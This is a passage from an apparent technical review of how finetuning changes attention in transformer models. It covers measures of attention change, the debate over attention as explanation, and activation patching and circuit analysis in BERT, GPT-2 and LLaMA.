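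The limit applies only to the change in $M$. In later layers the inputs also change, so the total change in the scores may not have low rank. A small LoRA rank therefore does not guarantee a small or simple change in attention.

### Why a key bias cancels

GPT-2 adds a bias vector to its queries and another to its keys. With both included, the dot product becomes

$$(W_Q h_t + b_Q)\cdot(W_K h_s + b_K) = h_t^\top M h_s + b_Q \cdot W_K h_s + b_K \cdot W_Q h_t + b_Q \cdot b_K.$$

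The last two terms do not depend on $s$, so they add the same amount to the score of every token at which the head could look. The softmax removes any such constant $c$, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor $e^c$. As *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) puts it in a theorem, only differences between scores affect attention. The earlier example shows the effect:

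| Change | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Add 0.5 to both scores | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Add 0.5 to the second score | 1, 0.5 | 0.622, 0.378 |

A change in the key bias adds the same amount to both scores, but a change in the query bias can raise one and not the other, because $b_Q \cdot W_K h_s$ differs between tokens. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that the key bias is redundant and argues that the value bias matters more than the query bias. The value bias doesn't affect the head's own attention pattern, though. It adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the pattern is, because the attention weights sum to one. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts value biases as redundant in multi-head attention too. Value biases can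 be redundant and still have an effect, because a bias after the output matrix can add the same vector.

In bias-only finetuning, the key bias receives no gradient from the task, and the query bias can change first-layer attention only by adding the same amount to a given token's score whichever position is attending. In the number task, it could make a first-layer head attend more to low numbers from every position, but not specifically to numbers lower than the one at the attending position. This restriction may have contributed to the different probe scores of the bias-only GPT-2, although the model's low accuracy could also explain them.

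The cancellation also depends on how a model represents position. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the token embeddings, but many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. If such a model adds a key bias before the rotation, the bias contributes a different amount to each position's score and does not cancel.

### Measures of change

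Researchers have several ways to compare a base model's attention pattern $p$ with the pattern $p'$ of a finetuned model on the same text. Cosine similarity treats the patterns as vectors and is 1 if they are identical:

$$\cos(p, p') = \frac{\sum_s p_s p'_s}{\lVert p \rVert\, \lVert p' \rVert}.$$

Researchers also compare entropy, the measure of spread from Hou and colleagues' pruning test, before and after finetuning:

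$$H(p) = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s.$$

Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it moves. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log ratio of old to new weights, using the old weights for the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{p'_s}.$$

For the running example, this is $0.731 \ln(0.731/0.622) + 0.269 \ln(0.269/0.378) \approx 0.026$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares this example with two other changes, setting the distance between neighbouring tokens to 1.

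| Before | After | Cosine | Change in entropy | Earth mover's distance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731, 0.269 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0.981 | +0.081 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| 0.731, 0.269 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.083 |

The second change leaves entropy the same, although the head now favours the other token. Cosine similarity barely reflects the third change, because the large first weight dominates it. This matters in practice because many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A probe that ignores the first token and picks the highest-weighted of the rest would change its answer in the third row, even though the cosine is 0.996.

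Earth mover's distance depends on how the distance between tokens is defined. If that distance is the number of positions between them, moving weight to a neighbour adds little to the total, even when the neighbour is a different number in a list and gives a different answer. KL divergence is more sensitive to small weights, but it isn't symmetric (0.028 for the first row in the other direction) and has no upper limit.

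KL values can also differ greatly between models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of about 7 to 10 for a fully finetuned Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B. In nats, a value of 7 would result if the base model put all its weight on one token and the finetuned model gave that token 0.09%.

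Measures of this kind don't show whether a change in attention affects the model's output. For instance, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving attention weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output.

### Early results on BERT

The early measurements used BERT and its relatives, whose heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues finetuned the 12-layer BERT on seven GLUE tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. For each head, they flattened the grid of attention weights into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors from before and after finetuning, averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task.

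The last two layers changed most on every task except detecting duplicate questions, and finetuning improved scores by an average of 35.9 points. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode task-specific features that account for the gain. The similarity scores alone cannot establish this, because they measure where attention changed, not which changes improved the answers. In another experiment, switching off attention in certain heads of finetuned BERT improved performance by up to 3.2 points, so not everything a finetuned head does is useful for the task.

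*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) used the same measure on BERT finetuned to tag parts of speech and to detect paraphrases, and again found large changes in the top layers and hardly any in the lower ones.

Kovaleva and colleagues also checked what the finetuned heads attended to. Some heads gave more attention to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks, and to negation words on another. But these weights were negligible compared with those on the two marker tokens BERT's input format adds at the start of a text and between sentences. An attention probe that averages over heads could easily miss these changes.

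The part of the output used for training can also affect attention patterns. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) finetuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The classifier on top of the model used only the first token's final vector in one version and the average of all tokens' final vectors in the other. They then measured the first token's attention on a separate set of sentences, half of which had two neighbouring words swapped.

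When the classifier used only the first token, the entropy of that token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers. When it used the average over all tokens, entropy changed little and fell slightly in the last layer. This fits Mosbach and colleagues' hypothesis that the first token has to gather information from more of the sentence when it is the classifier's only input. Because patterns with equal entropy can differ, they also computed the earth mover's distance from the base model's patterns. The largest changes were again in the last two layers of the first-token version.

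The two versions of RoBERTa had the same base model, task and data, so if several finetuning methods all train the model through the same position, a result they agree on may not extend to methods that use other positions. Hou and colleagues' four versions of GPT-2 all learned to give the answer at the last position, where the probe also reads attention.

Such a change in attention can also affect activation probes. After RoBERTa was finetuned on the grammar task, an activation probe on the first token's vector in the upper half of the model became 5.35 points better at detecting swapped words, while a probe on the average of all vectors gained only 1.74 points. Mosbach and colleagues think this happened because the first token had collected information already present elsewhere in the model, rather than because the model had learned much more about word order.

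### Changed patterns with nearly unchanged weights

*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) measured both attention patterns and the matrices that produce them in Arabic and English models. Younes finetuned an English BERT and AraBERTv02, an Arabic model of the same type, for named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, organisations and places in a text. He then computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention before and after finetuning, averaged over the test set.

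Layers 0 to 4 (of 12, numbered from 0) stayed mostly the same in both languages, and the clearest changes were in layers 8 to 11. In English, many heads in layers 9 to 11 fell below a similarity of 0.8. Fewer heads fell that far in Arabic, where the changes were more concentrated in particular heads.

Younes then compared each head's query, key and value matrices in the same way and found only small changes. The largest were in layer 0 for Arabic and layers 0 and 1 for English, whereas the attention patterns changed most near the top of the model.

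The three-part formula may explain this. Small updates in low layers alter the residual stream, later layers add to the difference, and the heads near the top receive quite different inputs. Measurements of the models' activations support this explanation. Younes compared token vectors in one sentence per language and found changes in the middle and final layers but almost none in the input embeddings. At the final layer, the similarity for some Arabic tokens was as low as 0.02.

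This does not prove that changed inputs caused most of the change in attention. Two matrices can have high cosine similarity even if they differ in the direction that matters for a particular attention score, and the comparison included value matrices, which don't affect a head's own pattern. A more direct test would apply the base model's query and key matrices to the finetuned model's inputs, and the finetuned model's matrices to the base model's inputs.

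A similarity score reveals little about how a head changed, since two heads with low scores changed in opposite directions. In the first Arabic test sentence, the head that changed most came to put most of its attention on the marker token at the end of the sentence. In the first English sentence, the head that changed most had put most of its attention on the end marker before finetuning and spread it over other tokens afterwards.

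The contrast between the languages is harder to interpret because the models had different pretraining data and the English finetuning set was larger. Younes suggests the larger set as one reason why English attention changed more widely. He also suggests that the Arabic model relied on simple cues that need little context.

### Document ranking with LoRA

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) measures how much attention goes to particular kinds of token in RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had finetuned to score how relevant a text is to a search query. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the finetuning applied rank-32 LoRA updates to the attention and MLP matrices of every layer.

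Perlman and colleagues studied three kinds of token pair. In lexical matching, a token attends to one from an identical word. In rarity pairs, a token attends to one from a word that is uncommon in the document collection. In document-query interaction, a document token attends to a query token. Query tokens can't attend to document tokens because the query comes first and the model can only attend backwards.

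Because the first token of the input absorbs so much of the attention, they left out every pair in which it is the token attended to. Their measure is the share of a head's remaining attention that goes to pairs with a given feature:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{(t,s) \in F} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{(t,s) \in R} A_{t,s}},$$

where $R$ is the set of all remaining pairs and $F$ contains those with the feature. If a head at one position gives 0.8 to the first token, 0.05 to a query word and 0.15 to the rest, the query's share is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The measure therefore picks up changes that the first token would otherwise hide. But if finetuning lowered the first token's weight to 0.6 and doubled all the others, the share would still be 25%, so the measure misses a general shift away from the first token.

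They averaged this share over 1,000 relevant query-document pairs and compared the finetuned model with its base:

| Feature | Change after finetuning |
|---|---|
| Lexical matching | Generally fell, especially from layer 11 on, but rose in the last layer |
| Rare words | Rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 on, with large differences between heads |
| Document tokens attending to the query | Rose in layers 8 to 22 |

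Lexical matching falls even though a shared word is an obvious sign of relevance. But the measure also counts a token that attends to itself as a match, so it does not isolate comparison between query and document. Perlman and colleagues attribute the rise in the last layer to tokens attending to themselves.

They also tested which layers' LoRA updates to attention helped. On 50 queries with 100 candidates each, the base model scored 0.199 and the finetuned model 0.911 on NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant text ranks nearer the top. They then restored the base model's attention matrices everywhere except in a window of six layers. With the best windows, which lay between layers 10 and 18, the model scored more than 0.4 above the base model, over half of the full gain.

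These windowed models kept the LoRA updates to the MLPs in all 32 layers, and those updates probably produced part of the gain. Comparing these models with the base model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the attention updates. The reverse test, which restored the base attention matrices in one window at a time and kept all other updates, gives cleaner evidence. The score fell most when the restored window was layers 13 to 18.

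Across windows of layers, the change in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping that window's updates. The correlation was 0.71 for document-query interaction and 0.37 for lexical matching, but 0.92 for a narrower form of matching, attention from document tokens to the same word in the query. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so these correlations rest on fewer independent cases than there are windows. Perlman and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

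It also doesn't show whether the LoRA updates to the query and key matrices produced the new patterns. The MLPs changed as well, so the middle layers may attend differently partly because their inputs are different. Measuring attention in the models with restored matrices would help separate the two causes.

Perlman and colleagues repeated the work on a second RankLLaMA, trained to rank whole documents instead of passages. The most important layers were again in the middle, from about layer 7 to 16, and document-query attention again coincided with them. Individual features varied in prevalence between the two models, although both had the same base model and finetuning method.

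### Training length, data quality and instruction tuning

Attention can also shift more than once during a single training run. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B to produce vectors that summarise a text. After about 100 training steps, the last token's attention in an example sentence had moved from the instructions in the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". With much longer training, it spread out more evenly and performance declined. A probe tested on one checkpoint could therefore give a different result on a later one from the same run.

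However, behaviour can change a lot with little change in attention. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models finetuned on clean data with models finetuned on corrupted data. Flipping 40% of the sentiment labels lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 91.3% to 75.5% and Qwen2-0.5B's from 94.4% to 57.7%. The study compared attention using KL divergence and a rank correlation between the weights of the most attended tokens, which shows whether their order changed. Both measures showed only small differences between the clean and noisy models. In GPT-2 and Qwen2, those differences were mostly in the early layers, unlike the changes in finetuned BERT. Similar attention is weak evidence that two finetuned models have learned the task equally well.

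Assistant models have usually gone through several kinds of finetuning, so changes in their attention are harder to trace to one cause. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on texts that repeat words. It measured the ratio of the attention a word's earlier occurrences received to the attention they would receive if it were spread evenly. This ratio was consistently high in base models and more variable in instruction-tuned ones. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it fell as model size increased, and it was below 1 in the largest model.

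Base models that attended more to earlier occurrences also showed a larger effect of repetition on their behaviour. This correlation was weak in instruction-tuned models, so the same attention score predicted their behaviour less well.

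## Can attention mislead about what a finetuned model computes?

An attention pattern can stay the same through finetuning while the computation around it changes, because finetuning can alter the value vectors, the output matrix and the MLPs.

### Same weights, different computation

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on token A and 0.1 on token B, both before and after finetuning. Each token contributes its value vector times its weight, so the size of the contribution is the weight times the vector's length. Now let finetuning swap the two lengths:

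| Token | Attention weight | Value length before | Contribution before | Value length after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Before finetuning, most of the head's output comes from B, although A gets nine times as much attention. After finetuning, nearly all of it comes from A. Taking A for the important token would be a mistake in the base model but correct in the finetuned one. Because the attention weights are the same in both models, cosine similarity, entropy and the other measures of change would show no difference, and neither would any attention probe, frozen or refitted.

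Large weights on short value vectors do occur in practice. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) reports that Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured contributions this way on 992 Wikipedia texts and found that BERT's marker tokens, which receive much of its attention, contribute little. But length is only a rough guide, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel.

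An attention probe can also miss changes to the MLPs. An MLP affects attention only in the layers above it, and the last layer's MLP has no layers above it. On a fixed text, no attention probe can detect how finetuning changes that MLP.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's outputs began with smaller models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to predict an answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, very different weights should change it.

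They first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and often found that the output barely changed. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same (within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 with either.

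Different attention patterns can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 1. The two patterns put weight on entirely different tokens, so their divergence is at its maximum, yet everything the model computes from that average must be identical.

Jain and Wallace also checked whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. On full film reviews, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network mixes the words together, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word there. Transformers have the same problem above the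 first layer, because lower layers have already moved information between positions.

One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the attention did change the output for patients with the disease, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that the model's own attention module might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

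Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made this last point their main objection. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters, so attention weights chosen separately for each text don't show that any real model would attend that way. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

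They first retrained the models with uniform attention. On two news datasets, F1 hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped both datasets, since a model that doesn't need learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied a lot between seeds, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns there less impressive.

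Next they trained complete models to imitate the original outputs while attending differently. For each text, the training loss was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{a,i} - \hat{y}_{b,i}| \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for the output probabilities, $\alpha$ for the attention weights, $a$ for the new model and $b$ for the original. A larger $\lambda$ rewards different attention more. On all four remaining datasets, they found models with about the original F1 and an average divergence above 0.4. But matching the outputs was harder than in Jain and Wallace's search, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

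Finally, they gave each model's attention weights to a simple classifier that looks at every word separately. If the weights mark the important words, they should help this classifier too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
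| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was the best guide, or very close to it, on every dataset. On full reviews, the model trained to attend differently itself had an F1 of 0.905, but its weights were a worse guide than uniform weights. Its recurrent layer presumably carried information from the important words to the positions the model attended to.

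Ordinary attention contained information about which words matter, but a model can give nearly the same answers without attending to those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the only faithful account of a model's reasoning. A claim about mechanism needs such an account rather than a merely plausible one.

Their trained alternatives are also closer to finetuning than Jain and Wallace's search is, because the comparison is between two full sets of parameters. They show that two models can agree in their answers and differ in their attention. The training deliberately pushed the attention apart, so they don't show how often this happens in normal finetuning.

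### The part of attention that cancels

Later work made the toy example with three tokens more general. Going from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0) adds (−0.5, 1, −0.5) to the weights, and the values 0, 1 and 2 turn that addition into zero. In general, let $a$ be a head's attention weights at one position and $V$ the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors. The head's weighted average is $aV$, and for any $x$ with $xV = 0$,

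$$(a + x)V = aV.$$

Brunner and colleagues (2020) therefore split $a$ into a part that $V$ cancels and a remainder at right angles to everything that $V$ cancels. They named the remainder effective attention. Sun and Marasović explain that $V$ must cancel some nonzero $x$ if there are more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. A head in the smallest GPT-2 has value vectors with 64 dimensions, so at the 100th position there are at least 36 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

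Hou and colleagues' main lists for GPT-2 had only 16 tokens. With so few tokens, exact cancellation requires some value vectors to be linear combinations of others, so it is probably not a serious problem for those results. It is more of a concern for LLaMA, whose value vectors have length 128, because a prompt with four solved problems is likely to have more than 128 tokens.

Sun and Marasović compared standard attention in BERT with effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out, on five GLUE tasks. In effective attention, the marker between sentences no longer dominated on most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more weight. The marker at the start of the text kept its weight. When they repeated Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison of BERT before and after finetuning with effective attention, the last two layers again changed most, so the earlier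 result was not just a product of weights that cancel out.

However, each model's value vectors determine which part cancels, so effective attention can change even if the attention pattern does not. If the values in the toy example changed from (0, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 0) and the weights stayed at (0.5, 0, 0.5), effective attention would change from (0, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.2, 0). Some of the change in BERT's last two layers could have come from changes in the values.

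Effective attention also depends on how one defines it. The weights (0, 0.2, 0.4) don't add up to one, and in other cases some weights are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes only changes that also leave the sum of the weights the same, so both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both methods correctly treat the two patterns as equivalent, but the first gives the first token a weight of 0 and the second gives it 1/3.

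Effective attention would also not have detected the swap between tokens A and B. If the two value vectors point in different directions, nothing cancels, so the effective weights are 0.9 and 0.1 both before and after the swap. Measuring the size of each contribution does detect the swap.

### Solving a task with uniform attention

In an extreme case, the attention pattern contains no information about the task and the model still solves it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types up to a maximum depth. After "{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". An intuitive way to find the right closing bracket is to attend to the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that do this.

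Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. What the second layer needs is for each matching pair of brackets to cancel out:

$$e^{z_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{z_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

where $z$ is a bracket's attention score and $v$ its value vector after the normalisation step has subtracted the mean. Many combinations of scores and values satisfy this condition. One of them sets every score to zero, which makes attention uniform, and gives matching brackets opposite value vectors. For "{", the vectors for "(" and ")" then add up to zero and only "{" is left. If several brackets are still open, the MLP can find the deepest one, because the vectors also encode depth.

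The proof assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Wen and colleagues call this a minimal first layer, and argue that a less restricted one would only add more solutions. The cancellation condition is necessary for models with the lowest possible squared error at every length, provided that every bracket's value vector still has an effect after normalisation. To show that the condition can be sufficient, they constructed a model with a six-layer MLP, which is deeper than the usual two. A second theorem covers nearly optimal models, in which the pairs must cancel approximately.

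Wen and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of length 50. All reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training, and models with attention forced to be uniform exceeded 99%. Most of the learned attention patterns did not single out the last open bracket. For one sequence, they compared the attention grids of models trained from 40 random starting points. The average sum of squared differences between grids was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random grids. With a minimal first layer, it was 0.24.

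Finetuned versions of one base model all start with the same attention, so they may differ much less than models trained from different random weights. Wen and colleagues don't establish what usually happens, only what is possible, and they do not rule out that informative patterns can emerge. Still, their result makes a low score on an attention probe weak evidence that the model lacks the procedure the probe is meant to detect.

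High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the correct parsing rule either. The models did far worse on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the rule. Hou and colleagues require that performance not drop significantly, but this condition would not exclude such models if the test lists resembled the training lists.

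### One reasoning path or several

Larger models have many heads in each layer, and several of them may produce the same answer at once. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for this in LLaMA-2-7B, which they did not finetune. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The problems were about invented creatures, so that the model could not rely on facts from pretraining. One problem states that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, then asks whether Max is bright.

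Dutta and colleagues divided the written solution into ten steps and scored how much each head mattered. They then replaced the outputs of the less important heads with averages from other texts. Keeping about 400 of the 1,024 heads preserved over 90% of the original accuracy. For each remaining head, they checked which word its output favoured most. At every step, several heads favoured the correct word, all of them in the second half of the model.

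They then traced where those heads got the word by following each head's attention to earlier positions, identifying the heads that had written the relevant information there, and repeating this down to the first layer. Some trails led to the question, some to the reasoning the model had already written, and some to the solved examples in the prompt. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model runs several algorithms in parallel.

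The evidence that heads work in parallel is stronger than the evidence that they use different algorithms, because two heads could apply the same copying operation to different parts of the text. The trails also rely partly on attention weights, which can mislead about what a head moves. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the finding as shortcuts that run alongside the step-by-step procedure, but the trails mainly show where heads pick up the answer.

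Hou and colleagues, by contrast, inferred a single reasoning path in GPT-2 and the original LLaMA. Neither group tested the other's finding. The two studies used different models and problems, and Hou and colleagues looked at one-token answers, which leave no room for the model's written reasoning, one of the sources that Dutta and colleagues found.

The two studies also use "path" differently. Hou and colleagues mean the order in which a model uses the facts, while Dutta and colleagues mean a chain of heads that carries a word to the output. Several chains of heads can use the facts in the same order, and these would be hard to distinguish with MechanisticProbe, which averages over heads. Hou and colleagues also left out ProofWriter problems with more than one annotated tree, where different orders would be easiest to find.

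### What a control baseline catches and what needs a causal test

A control baseline detects errors from the probe or its input, such as a classifier that memorises labels, or attention that reflects which tokens are in the text even in an untrained model. It cannot detect mistaken conclusions about how the model uses its attention. In the example of tokens A and B, finetuning changes neither the raw score nor the baseline, so the corrected score stays the same too.

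Finding such errors requires a causal test, and the test has to change the right component:

| Possible error | Causal test |
|---|---|
| The pattern fits the task, but the answer doesn't depend on it | Replace the attention weights with those from another input and keep the values |
| The weights are the same, but a different token now dominates | Keep the weights and replace one token's value vector at a time |
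| The pattern looks uninformative, but the head is essential | Replace the head's whole output |
| Several heads produce the answer in parallel | Replace their outputs one at a time and then together |

A single test is easy to misread. In Wen and colleagues' uniform-attention models, replacing the attention weights with uniform ones would change nothing, but the models still need the values those weights average. Hou and colleagues' pruning test has the opposite limitation, because it removed weights and values together and so cannot separate their effects.

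Causal tests can also mislead. Dutta and colleagues warn that when researchers switch off one part of a large model, other parts can take over its function, so a head may seem unimportant when it is not. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial attention weights applies to any test that imposes them. The model may fail because it has never had to work with such weights, not because its answer depended on the original pattern. Researchers can reduce this risk by using weights from a similar input and by checking that the answer changes in the direction expected from the claimed mechanism.

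## Do the same attention heads do the work after finetuning?

Finetuning can change where a model's heads attend without changing which heads it relies on for its answers, and vice versa. Researchers find out which heads a model relies on by intervening on them, mostly with activation patching or a faster approximation called edge attribution patching.

### Activation patching

Suppose a model reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the" and gives "apple" a probability of 0.60. To test whether one head matters for this answer, researchers take three steps:

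1. They run the model on a corrupted input, such as the same text with other boxes and objects, and store the head's output.
2. They run the model on the original input again, replace the head's output with the stored one, and let the later layers compute from there.
3. They compare the new probability of "apple" with the old one. If it falls to 0.45, the relative change is (0.45 − 0.60)/0.60, or −25%.

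A variant called path patching sends the replaced output to only one later component, while all the others receive the original. This shows which heads act through which other heads.

Patching has an advantage over switching a head off, because the model receives an output that the head really produces on similar text. But the result depends on the corrupted input. A head that does the same thing on the original and corrupted inputs gets a score of zero, even if the model could not answer without it. Neither method separates the effect of the head's attention pattern from that of its values.

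### Edge attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run for every component. That is manageable for the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, but researchers often want to test edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. The same model has 32,491 edges if you count each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching all of them from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation. First, the researchers choose a metric $L$, such as how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer. They then record what each component sends out on the clean input ($a$) and on the corrupted input ($a'$). Finally, they compute the gradient of $L$ on the clean input, which shows how strongly the metric responds to a small change in what the receiving component $v$ reads. The edge's score is

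$$S = \left|(a - a') \cdot \nabla_{v} L\right|.$$

This is accurate if $L$ responds linearly but can fail badly otherwise. Suppose $L$ rises with a single number until that number reaches 2, then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers $L$ from 2 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP scores the edge 0.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two values. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, which gives a score of 1.8, close to the true effect of 2. Attention heads are prone to this problem, because a head with nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes in its scores.

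The edges or components with the highest scores make up a circuit. To test it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit, often by replacing outputs with their averages. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

### Tasks the base model could already do

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the heads that the original LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of objects in boxes. Each text described seven boxes, and the task was to name what one of them contained. The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that affect it directly and then the heads that affect those. This circuit had 72 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it plays a role.

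They then kept only these heads in three finetuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and leaving the MLPs unchanged. Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of about zero.

| Model | Finetuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
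| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In the two models finetuned on arithmetic, the heads that the base model used did better on their own than the whole base model. So finetuning made those heads more effective, although the finetuned models also needed other heads to reach their full accuracy.

To see which others, Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat-7B and found 175 heads. The table compares the two circuits.

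| Group of heads | Role | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | Attend within their own part of the text | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | Find the position of the correct object | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | Carry that position to the last token | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Value fetchers | Attend to the object and fetch its name | 40 | 68 | 27 |

Three quarters of the original heads (54 of 72) are in the new circuit. Prakash and colleagues conclude that finetuning inserted additional components, but the new circuit is larger partly because they started with more heads. Path patching ranks heads without giving a cutoff, and they chose to start with 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before dropping those that contributed little. When they ran Llama-7B with only the 175 heads from Goat-7B, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, so many of the additional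 heads were probably useful before finetuning.

The groups also kept the same roles. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from a second text, chosen so that each possible role predicted a different answer. For example, if a group carries positions, patching it from a text where the correct object comes third should make the model name the third object. The test worked in all four models for every group except the structure readers. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what those heads do and named them after their attention patterns.

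Finally, they ran a finetuned model and the base model, Llama-7B, on the same text and patched the outputs of selected heads from the finetuned model into the base model. Patching only the value fetchers' outputs raised the base model's accuracy to that of the finetuned models, and patching the position transmitters' outputs also helped. The base model could evidently use the finetuned model's activations without any translation. But the patched outputs depend on both where the heads attended and what they read there, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from better attention.

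For evidence about attention itself, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, scored heads by where they look while the model copies. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating it. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model is generating that token and the head's highest attention weight falls on it. The retrieval score is

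$$\frac{\text{number of needle tokens credited to the head}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}},$$

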